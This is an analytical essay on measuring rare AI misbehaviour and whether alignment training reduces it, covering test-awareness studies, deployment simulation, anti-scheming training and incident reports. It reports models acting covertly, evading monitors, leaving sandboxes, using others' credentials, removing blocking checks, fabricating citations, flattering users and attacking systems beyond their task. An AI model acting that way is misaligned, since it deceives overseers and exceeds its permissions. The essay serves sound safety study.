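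4. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find *S*, the share of all test queries that score at least as high, and fit the straight line ln *S* = *aψ* + *b*.
5. To forecast the worst of *n* queries, set *S* to 1/*n*, find the score at that point on the line, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues argue that the pattern that produces a straight line here should apply to language models.

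Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴ (0.01%), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻² (1%). The exponent halves, from −4 to −2, when the query is ten times rarer. If the trend follows a straight line, the exponent will keep halving, to −1 (10%) for one query in 10,000 and −0.5 (about 32%) for one in 100,000.

| How rare the query is | Its chance of producing the behaviour | Basis |
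|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 32% | Forecast |

A tester who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would probably see no failures. If the pattern continued, 100,000 real queries would produce about six failures.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a model wrote 100,000 queries, and the team used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the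 scores. An underestimate can lead a developer to release a model that it would otherwise have held back.

They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different standing instructions, then asked it multiple-choice questions with options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown. For cases where no instruction in the test set had made the bad option the more likely choice, they forecast how often one would do so in a larger set. The forecasts were off by about a factor of ten on average, compared with more than 10,000 for the simpler method. An estimate within a factor of ten is crude, but it can still distinguish a fault that will appear daily from one that will probably never appear. However, choosing an answer to a multiple-choice question is different from taking an action, and the largest deployment they simulated was only about 1,000 times the size of the test set.

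The method relies on test queries and real queries coming from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of queries in the same proportions. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when that mix changes, and they note that attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model. If 1% of queries after release are of a new kind, and the model fails on 1% of those, the overall failure rate will be at least one in 10,000, however low the forecast was.

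Forecasting the probability of a behaviour can give warning of a rare fault that will appear simply because more people are using the model. It works less well when conditions change. Grok's extremist posts began when xAI changed the model's instructions, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face changed their behaviour after finding a shared message board. A forecast based on the earlier conditions would not have covered either case. Researchers also have to name a behaviour before they can measure its probability, so the method cannot help with a fault that nobody has imagined.

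### When a model recognises the test

OpenAI calls a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published on 3 December 2026, warns that evaluation awareness could make developers overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave in use. More capable models are better at noticing inconsistent tool results, artificial data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A scenario that looked realistic to one generation of models may therefore look fake to the next. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report on the two models, which found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

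People usually worry that a model will behave better when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) cautions that this might explain some of the apparent improvement in its own results.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite in a study for OpenAI. They tested whether six models, working as agents on long tasks, respected the warnings they came across, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test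 cases, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

The models often misidentified the purpose of the test. According to Infobae, they succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly identified it as a test of respect for warnings, but in 22.8% when they identified it as a test of resistance to prompt injection. A model checking for planted instructions could easily treat a genuine warning in a file as a trick.

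The scenarios that invited a wrong guess may also have been harder, so these figures alone don't prove that the guess caused the behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the models. Telling them that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them the correct objective and telling them an incorrect one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions. At least in this setting, what a model believed about the purpose of the test affected its behaviour.

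Hsu and Arnesen's test made the models look worse than they were, but a different test, whose purpose the models inferred correctly, might make them look better. Developers therefore can't treat a test score as an upper limit on how well a model will behave in real use. No single correction will work either, because the size and direction of the error depend on what each model infers each test is for. According to OpenAI, models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still useful for comparing models.

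The study is a limited guide to other tests because it covers only six models and one kind of decision. Infobae also reports that the test cases only approximately matched real ones. The figures on test awareness count only cases in which a model wrote that it might be in a test. thezvi argues that GPT-6 Astra was already recognising tests without saying so, and if that is common, the true rates are higher.

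OpenAI also studies a broader habit it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or oversee its work, whether or not it is in a test. OpenAI found that this reasoning increased during some of the reinforcement learning it used to improve the capabilities of o3 and later models. It can also occur in real use, where a model might mistake an odd situation for a test and act on a wrong guess about what the test rewards. The agent that wrote the email-copying scripts similarly blamed an oddity of the test environment.

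### What each kind of testing can estimate

Developers can compensate for some of these weaknesses by combining several kinds of testing. *How we measure alignment* describes three: fixed tests, observation during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave. Williams and colleagues developed simulated deployment, which replays earlier conversations using a new model.

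| Method | What it can estimate | What it cannot estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tests | Whether a known fault has returned, and which models have it worse | How often the fault will occur in use, or anything about faults nobody has thought of |
| Simulated deployment | How often fairly common faults will occur in conversations like earlier ones | Very rare faults, new kinds of use, and the effects of real tools |
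| Observation in use | How often a fault actually occurs, if reviewers can recognise it | Anything about a new model before people start using it |
| Adversarial auditing | Whether a fault is possible, and what can trigger it | How often it will occur, or whether it is absent when the search finds nothing |

OpenAI often writes a fixed test after it identifies a failure. Its tests for the GPT-6.2 models check, among other things, whether agents get around restrictions, hide obstacles from users, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Because these tests stay the same from one model to the next, they are useful for checking whether an update has made a known problem worse. OpenAI missed GPT-4o's flattery before release in 2025 partly because it had no such test for sycophancy.

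In simulated deployment, the developer takes conversations that people had with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. The rate of misbehaviour in these replies serves as a forecast, which Williams and colleagues can compare with the actual rate after release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method correctly predicted trends in errors 92% of the time in tests with GPT-5 models. That is encouraging, but predicting whether a rate will rise or fall is easier than predicting the rate itself.

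A blog post, *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), states that deployment simulation cannot measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. With ten million messages a day, a fault just below that limit would still appear almost 50 times daily. Developers could perhaps lower the limit by using the replayed conversations as test queries in the method of Jones and colleagues, and measuring the chance of a bad reply to each. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents simulation as a supplement to targeted tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour).

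Replaying a conversation also doesn't show how the new model's mistakes can build on each other, because the model adds only one reply to a conversation that an older model helped to write. A model that goes wrong only after relying on several of its own bad guesses could therefore do well in the simulation.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions have consequences. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes simulated tests of customer service agents in which a stand-in that returned made-up results replaced any tool that would change something. The developers could run 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes, and they caught faulty tool calls and a configuration error before these affected customers. But they could not test side effects, delays or changes that persist from one conversation to the next. Made-up results can also reveal to a model that it is being tested.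 According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a model may notice inconsistencies in simulated tool responses even when the conversation itself is real.

Observing a system in use avoids these problems because nothing is simulated. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that users were becoming upset or discouraged, then look for anything the assistant had done to cause it. This method can find faults that nobody predicted. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet program to delete certain data. The assistant wrote one that deleted entire rows, without asking what the user meant or suggesting a backup.

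However, the user had already lost the data by then. A search that starts from users' reactions will also miss faults they enjoy, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which may have improved many users' moods. When an agent works unattended, nobody can react until someone looks at the result. To estimate how often faults occur overall, a developer would also need to check a random sample of conversations, including those in which the user seemed satisfied.

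Adversarial auditing can find faults before users do. According to Infobae, OpenAI's auditing agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were blocking their progress, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and made up records without telling the user. OpenAI acknowledges that the results depend on the auditors' access and resources, and that they don't show how often the problems occur in real use. Suppose an auditor finds a situation in which a model misbehaves half the time. The audit can't show how common that situation is among real tasks. If it arises in one task in 1,000, the model will misbehave in one task in 2,000 for this reason alone, but if it arises in only one in a billion, hardly anyone will ever see the fault.

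Outside experts have begun to examine some of this evidence. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with four independent organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months assessing claims, including claims about whether strong tests can provoke a model into working against its developers and whether models have attempted this during internal use. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the published reports, but it may not remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Better access would let outsiders check whether OpenAI had overlooked or misread a failure, but by the rule of three,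 even a clean record would only put an upper limit on the likely failure rate.

A developer can also release a model gradually, so that the first users provide a larger and more realistic test. If a service handles ten million uses a day and sends 1% of them to the new model, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses will appear about ten times on the first day. A one-in-a-million fault will take about ten days to appear on average, and 30 days to have a 95% chance of appearing. Gradual release helps only if someone notices the fault and can stop the release. OpenAI concluded from its trial of the long-running model that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour, and that developers also need close monitoring, safeguards that can intervene, and the ability to pause a model or restore the previous version.

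## Does alignment training make such events rarer?

To find out whether alignment training makes sudden misbehaviour rarer, researchers would have to compare the same model with and without the training. They would need to test both versions in situations the training did not cover, because sudden failures often arise in conditions nobody foresaw. They would also need to report how often each version failed and how uncertain those rates were.

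The size of the effect can be very uncertain even when training appears to help. If a model misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 tests before training and in 5 of 1,000 afterwards, the best estimate is a fourfold reduction, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5-fold to 11-fold. For a one-in-a-million fault, researchers would need about 24 million tests of each version to have an even chance of detecting that training had halved the rate. Published experiments therefore use artificial situations that provoke misbehaviour often enough to measure. A reduction in these situations may or may not carry over to rare failures in real use.

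### Training models not to act covertly

One of the experiments closest to this question dates from September 2025. Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules before starting a task. The rules prohibited covert action, such as lying or secretly breaking a restriction. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports that, on tests that differed from the training tasks, the rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

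In unfamiliar situations, the same models acted covertly about thirty times less often after training than before. A few serious failures remained. The 0.4% rate does not predict how often this would happen in ordinary use, where most tasks give a model little reason to act covertly.

Evaluation awareness makes the size of the effect uncertain. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and they acted covertly less often when they believed this. If training also made them better at spotting tests, some of the measured improvement would not carry over to real use.

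A rough calculation shows how much test recognition could matter. Assume that a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, and that o3 recognised none of the tests before training. If it recognised 80% of them afterwards, that alone would cut its overall rate of covert action fivefold. Its rate in the tests it did not recognise would then have fallen from 13% to 2%, a large improvement but far less than thirtyfold. For recognition to explain the whole fall, o3 would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests after training. Training therefore probably did change the models' behaviour, but nobody can say precisely by how much.

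### Ten failures and how researchers measured success

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), Anthropic's researchers used AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods that would reduce a wider range of misbehaviour. They targeted ten common failures, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking, power seeking and obeying instructions planted in a document. The agents worked mainly on small open models with two to seven billion weights, and trained a model with each method for about half an hour on one chip.

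For each failure, the agents tried to raise a model's scores on three to five tests without seeing the test questions. The researchers measured success on each test by the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

(*score after training* − *score before*) / (1 − *score before*).

A model that went from 60% to 70% would close a quarter of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the shares from *n* tests using the geometric mean, which multiplies the shares together and takes the *n*th root, so a method had to help on every test to score above zero. If a method closes 90% of the gap on two tests but none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 60% and the geometric mean is zero.

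Chen and colleagues looked for side effects with tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's. This check detects only large losses. On a test of 500 questions, a model that gets 70% right has an interval of about four percentage points either way, so its score could fall by seven points without the method being rejected. They acknowledge that their methods may also have harmed abilities they did not measure.

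For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test hidden from the agents. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also held for almost every failure in audits, where another AI system spent up to five turns trying to elicit the bad behaviour. The audits are especially useful evidence because the researchers did not use them to choose between methods.

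When a method is chosen for having the best score, that score tends to overstate how well it works. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure. If none of these had any effect, and chance alone typically moved their scores by two points, the best would still look about five points better than the original model. A few agents tried to exploit this by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. This happened in 26 of the 1,601 attempts, and the researchers excluded those results.

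The improvement was partial, and in side experiments on sycophancy the full system closed between a fifth and a third of the gap. Methods that the agents developed against a single test did not generalise, so the range of tests mattered too. This is a problem for sudden and unexpected behaviour, because nobody can write a test for a failure they have not imagined. Chen and colleagues make the same point, noting that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is new or was too minor in earlier models for anyone to measure.

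The team also tried the approach on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only a little alignment training. An agent built on a slightly less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, designed about 2,400 training examples to reduce all ten failures at once. The researchers rejected any solution that significantly worsened any of the failures, made the model refuse more harmless requests or increased its evaluation awareness. The best solution scored 65% for alignment, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full training. These scores come from the same kind of audit the agent was optimising for, so they are weaker evidence of generalisation than the hidden tests on the small models.

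None of these experiments shows whether the gains last. Chen and colleagues did not test their models after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, during which models can learn to cheat and the cheating can spread to other behaviour. Leaving the research to AI is also risky. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, making developers wrongly confident in a model. Fixed tests reduce this risk for failures that people know how to measure, but many other tasks in alignment research depend on judgement.

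Wang and colleagues' results with GPT-4o are less encouraging, because safety training gave the model no visible protection against fine-tuning on bad advice. Training can therefore reduce a failure in researchers' tests and still leave the model vulnerable to further training.

### Why comparing chatbots doesn't answer the question

In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a study of how ten chatbots responded to users who seemed to be planning violence. According to Johnson and Huo, the share of harmful responses ranged from 31% to 100%. Leading chatbots generally receive alignment training, so the study is good evidence that the training does not reliably prevent such responses. But it provides little evidence about how much the training helps, because it did not test versions of the chatbots without that training.

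The gap between the best and worst chatbots may have little to do with alignment training. A chatbot consists of a model, its standing instructions and often a separate filter that checks messages. Two companies might use the same model, with the same training, which gives a harmful answer 60% of the time. If one company adds a filter that blocks half of those answers, the study would record 60% for the unfiltered chatbot and 30% for the filtered one.

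Johnson and Huo point out that GPT-2, which has no alignment training, can tip from good answers to bad ones, and that current commercial chatbots do so as well. They infer that the training reshapes the underlying mechanism but does not remove it. That may be right, but it doesn't show whether the training makes tipping rarer, just as the fact that people die in car crashes with and without seat belts doesn't show whether seat belts save lives.

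Testing the models directly removes some of these complications. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic ran its tests on its own models and OpenAI's (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). It tested them through the developer interfaces instead of the chatbots, and the companies relaxed some of their filters. OpenAI's o3 did as well as Anthropic's models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with harmful requests. But o3 also differs from GPT-4o in how it reasons and in the rest of its training, so the result does not show what alignment training contributed.

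Bowman and colleagues also warn that the scores are not meaningful in absolute terms, because they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. But clear differences between models' scores generally reflect differences in behaviour.

In the longer conversations, when a simulated user expressed what seemed to be delusions, the models usually disagreed at first and suggested seeking help. If the user ignored this, the model often became encouraging within a few turns. Comparing only first replies would therefore have overstated how well the models' training protected such users.

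### Astra and its predecessors

Comparing successive models from one developer has similar problems. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, studied three OpenAI models in a simulated computer network. It checked whether they would attack software outside their assigned task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this activity.

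OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, a few weeks before AISI published these figures, and described it as better aligned than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal programming work. Both results could be correct, because a model can behave better in everyday programming and worse in a simulated security test. Average behaviour on one kind of task is weak evidence of behaviour on the other.

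AISI's figures also combine a model's tendency to attack with its ability to succeed. As an invented example, if Sol attempted an attack in 60% of runs and succeeded in about a tenth of those attempts, it would complete one in 6.3% of runs. If Astra attempted one in only 32% of runs but succeeded nine times in ten, it would complete one in about 29%. Astra would then complete far more attacks despite attempting about half as many. Differences in success rate probably don't fully explain AISI's figures, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the earlier models, whether or not it completed the attack.

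The simulation's replies may also have affected the models' behaviour. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the other two models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Alignment training is meant to produce behaviour like asking permission, but asking prevents harm only if the model also waits for a clear answer. AISI could find out how much the reply contributed by repeating the runs with a plain refusal.

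Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only certain local systems were part of the task. This suggests that the behaviour was not just a misunderstanding, but AISI describes simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. Astra may have acted differently because it had noticed signs that the environment was not real.

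OpenAI's comparison counts only misbehaviour that was noticed and flagged. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating details there. If monitors caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and 45% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if the two models behaved equally badly. OpenAI notes that its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to evade them, so the effect on ordinary tasks may be much smaller.

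Even a perfect measurement would not isolate the effect of alignment training, because so much changed between the two models. Astra is more capable, and OpenAI's alignment improvements ranged from the text it used in the earliest stage of training to how it graded answers during reinforcement learning.

Other recent versions don't show steady progress either. According to thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, agents' destructive deletions of data fell by about two-thirds between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 could recover the data about half the time. But GPT-5.5 also appeared to pretend to be human and give overconfident answers more often than its predecessor, though OpenAI suspected that false alarms might explain this. OpenAI then found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted.

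The safety report on the GPT-6.2 models, which thezvi quotes, describes results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. However, the new models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. They had also become easier to manipulate, and after finding this, OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because the models are becoming more capable and the tests more misleading. The rise in evaluation awareness supports the claim that the tests are becoming more misleading, but it does not show that the models behave worse in use, since Hsu and Arnesen found that recognising a test can lower a model's score as well as raise it.

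A developer could answer the question much better by comparing copies of a single model saved before and after alignment training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI will give its outside assessors access to such copies, along with training data and monitoring systems, when an evaluation requires them. One of the assessors, Transluce, will examine what OpenAI's own alignment tests miss. If assessors ran both copies through the same long tasks, without filters and with the same replies from the simulated users, they would remove most of the differences that make Astra and Sol hard to compare.

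### Consistently wrong or erratic?

An average failure rate also hides an important difference between models that always fail in certain situations and models that fail unpredictably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure this difference by splitting a model's error into two parts. Bias is the error that remains when they average many attempts at the same task, so it shows how consistently wrong the model is. Variance measures how much the attempts differ from one another. The two parts add up to the total:

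error = bias² + variance.

The researchers define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

The split between bias and variance is easy to calculate for a single kind of misbehaviour. If a good outcome counts as 0 and a bad one as 1, the average outcome in a particular situation is *p*, the chance of a bad outcome. The target is 0, so the bias is *p* and its square is *p*². The variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The squared bias and the variance add up to *p*, the failure rate. The table compares two invented models that both fail 1% of the time overall.

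| Model's behaviour | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 1% of the time in every situation | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% |
| Always fails in 1% of situations, never in the rest | 0.01 | 0 | 0% |

A user of the erratic model could usually get a good result by trying again. Retrying would not help with the consistent model, but a developer who found the trigger could reproduce the fault every time. Either model could surprise people who had used it for months without trouble.

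Hägele and colleagues measured how much of the error in models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini came from variance, typically with at least 30 attempts at each task. The tasks included programming and questions about science and safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error when a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficult tasks tend to take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were still more erratic, although their accuracy was similar. Larger models in the Qwen3 family were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but not on the hardest ones.

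Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even when variance itself has fallen. For example, if bias² falls from 0.10 to 0.01 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.05, variance's share of the error rises from 50% to 83%. Most of the tests also had correct answers, so they measure mistakes on tasks better than sudden changes in behaviour.

Hägele and colleagues compared models by size and length of reasoning but did not compare models with and without alignment training, so it is uncertain whether such training reduces consistent errors, erratic ones or both. In principle it can reduce both. It makes highly rated answers more likely, which corrects consistent mistakes that raters notice. It can also narrow the range of a model's answers, which makes them less erratic. But these effects are most reliable in situations like those in the training data. An agent working for several hours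 passes through many situations that no rater has seen, and each small deviation changes what it does next.

Alignment training can also add to bias. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developer intended. More training can close the first gap, but if the objective is wrong, it makes the model more reliably wrong. In the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, training with a poorly balanced set of rewards made the model flatter users consistently rather than occasionally.

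When a model only has to answer a question, averaging several answers is a simpler way to reduce variance. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers to each science question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, so averaging eight answers cut it to about an eighth, while bias stayed the same. An agent usually cannot do this with its actions, because actions such as deleting an inbox cannot be repeated and averaged.

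Researchers could measure the effect of alignment training by taking versions of a model with and without it and restarting each many times from the same points in long tasks. If the training mainly reduced bias, the trained version would misbehave less on average, but its failures would be harder to reproduce. Developers would then see fewer incidents, and each would be more surprising.

### What incident reports can and cannot show

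Reports of real incidents avoid the artificiality of tests but seldom include the information needed to calculate a rate. OpenAI published its first six reports of misaligned behaviour in September 2026, under a new voluntary framework. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Outsiders had sometimes reported incidents before OpenAI did, including one earlier that month in which its agents used a German wiki page as a message board.

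The six reports describe different kinds of behaviour and are not a representative sample. Business Today's *From rogue uploads to hallucinated data* notes that OpenAI found the behaviours during training and evaluation over about six months, so the reports are weak evidence of how often customers encounter such problems. Some of the reports give no count. In one, a model solved a problem by itself and then made up a web citation because the instructions required one. OpenAI said this had happened multiple times since October 2025, but Forlini points out that it did not say how often.

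The number of incidents also depends on what counts as one. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and most people would call that a single incident. A model wrote itself stray instructions in 27 summaries, and OpenAI treated these as one report. If agents that are more capable act together where earlier agents acted alone, the number of incidents could fall while the amount of misbehaviour rises.

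California sued OpenAI in November 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. If the allegation is correct, 80 incidents may well be too many, especially if some were serious. But nobody can tell from the number whether alignment training is working without also knowing how many tasks the agents performed and how many incidents went unnoticed or unreported.

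The next table uses invented figures to show how misleading a count can be.

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks performed by agents | 100 million | 400 million |
| Incidents per 10 million tasks | 4 | 2 |
| Incidents that occur | 40 | 80 |
| Share that the developer detects and publishes | 10% | 50% |
| Published incidents | 4 | 40 |

The agents in this example have become twice as safe per task, but the published count has risen tenfold. If use or disclosure fell, the count could drop while the agents became more dangerous. Both kinds of mismatch are plausible, because the use of agents has grown quickly and OpenAI changed its disclosure policy in the middle of the relevant period.

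AISI's report on an incident in its own testing gives a more useful count because it includes the number of runs. AISI ran a security exercise 122 times, and in 10 of those runs agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. That is a rate of about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 14%. AISI recorded 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters switched off. The rate applies to one difficult exercise, not to ordinary use. A comparison of the two models would also have to account for how many runs each had.

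OpenAI has published a few figures of this kind, including the share of summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra that contained instructions for their successors to hide mistakes, and it could publish more. OpenAI says it now monitors every customer task in which Astra uses tools, so it should know the number of tasks and flags. To show a trend, it would need to keep the definition of an incident fixed and have people check a random sample of unflagged tasks for each new model. Without that check, a model that had learned to reveal less in its reasoning would look like one that had learned to behave better.

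## Could any amount of alignment rule such events out?

So far, alignment training has at best made misbehaviour rarer in tests without eliminating it. Several researchers argue that no amount of training could guarantee that a system never misbehaves. Some add that even perfectly aligned systems would cause harm together.

### Behaviour that training suppresses but does not remove

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a suitable prompt can bring out bad behaviour however rare training has made it. They score each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved component, much like the careful and malicious characters in the earlier fine-tuning example.

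The theorem assumes that the bad component starts with a weight *α* above zero and that its average score stays at or below some negative number *γ*, whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the two components remain distinguishable however long the text becomes, so that sentences typical of the bad component are always less likely to come from the good one. *β* measures this difference. On average, each such sentence in the prompt multiplies the odds of the bad component by at least *e*^*β*.

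Given these assumptions, some prompt will push the model's average score below *γ* + *ε*, for any margin *ε* above zero. The prompt needs no more than about

(1/*β*) × (ln(1/*α*) + ln(1/*ε*) + ln 4)

sentences. Suppose that *α* is one in a billion and *β* is 5, so each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148. The bad component's share is 0.3% after three sentences, 33% after four and 99% after five. If further training made *α* a thousand times smaller, an attacker would need only 1.4 more sentences. Generating 100 answers and choosing the best would add less than one.

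Wolf and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 2 13B chat, which had received alignment training. They fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and used its output as prompts for the original, which lost its alignment after about three sentences. A standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The copy was only a stand-in for a bad component within the original, because nobody knows how to extract one from a model.

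They also estimated that *β* was about five times larger in the aligned model than in the version without alignment training. They conjecture that training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to trigger. For example, if training cut *α* from one in a thousand to one in a trillion but raised *β* from 4 to 20, the bad component would reach an even share after 1.4 sentences instead of 1.7.

The abstract describes the theorem as covering any behaviour with a finite probability, but the theorem's assumptions require more than that. Suppose a model writes a bad sentence at random once in a billion, regardless of what came before. Five bad sentences in the prompt would not change that rate. A model with a hidden bad component of the same weight would fail equally rarely on its first sentence, but almost always after those five. The persona features that researchers have found in GPT-4o and other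 models suggest that real models are closer to the second case, but don't establish that the theorem's assumptions hold exactly.

The theorem would not apply if training removed the bad component completely, because *α* would be zero. But clean tests can't confirm this, since they can't distinguish zero from a sufficiently small number. Removing the component may also remove useful knowledge. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognises an undisclosed flaw in a common encryption library while building a secure chat program. The model only avoids the faulty function, but an attacker may be able to locate the flaw from its unusual workaround.

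The theorem also doesn't estimate how often failures will happen in ordinary use. Most users don't fill their prompts with text that a malicious character would write. But an agent's context can fill with such text without an attacker if its own bad output stays there. Developers also have options that the theorem doesn't cover, such as limiting prompt length or adjusting the model's activations while it runs.

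### What no program can decide

Another argument comes from the theory of computation. In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether the given program will eventually stop when run on that input. Later results extend this limit to other questions about what programs do.

An agent might check the even numbers above 2 one at a time and delete its user's inbox if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that no such number exists, so the inbox is safe only if he was right. A method that could determine, for every possible agent, whether it will ever take a given action would also solve Turing's halting problem, so no such method can exist.

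Now suppose the agent checks only numbers up to 1,000. Anyone can run it to the end and see that it deletes nothing. Turing's result still holds for programs in general, but it does not make this agent's behaviour unpredictable.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) shows that no procedure can decide, for every AI system, whether it will always satisfy a given test of its behaviour. But it argues that developers could still build aligned systems by designing them with guarantees from the start, instead of trying to align an arbitrary system afterwards.

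Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that misalignment is inevitable in any sufficiently general AI. They construct an agent that runs another program internally and gives stable answers only if that program stops. No method can predict, for every agent of this kind, whether its answers will be stable. They then extend the result to any agent based on a language model. This does not follow, because the construction shows that every general method fails on some agents, but not whether a particular agent is one of them.

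The property they chose is also a poor measure of alignment, because an agent may settle on a harmful answer or keep alternating between harmless ones. Unpredictability does not imply misalignment either, since a system can behave well even if nobody can prove that it always will. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), which announced the paper's publication in the journal *PNAS Nexus*, describes the impossible goal as "perfect guaranteed alignment". The argument gives much better support to this narrower claim that perfect alignment cannot be guaranteed.

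Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also appeal to Kurt Gödel's proof that any sufficiently powerful and consistent formal system contains true statements it cannot prove. They argue that a general AI will encounter such statements and have to guess. They accept that more limited systems are predictable, but consider them too weak for general intelligence. However, people can still prove some simple properties of a powerful system. For example, a general-purpose computer with no network connection can't send email, however complicated its programs are.

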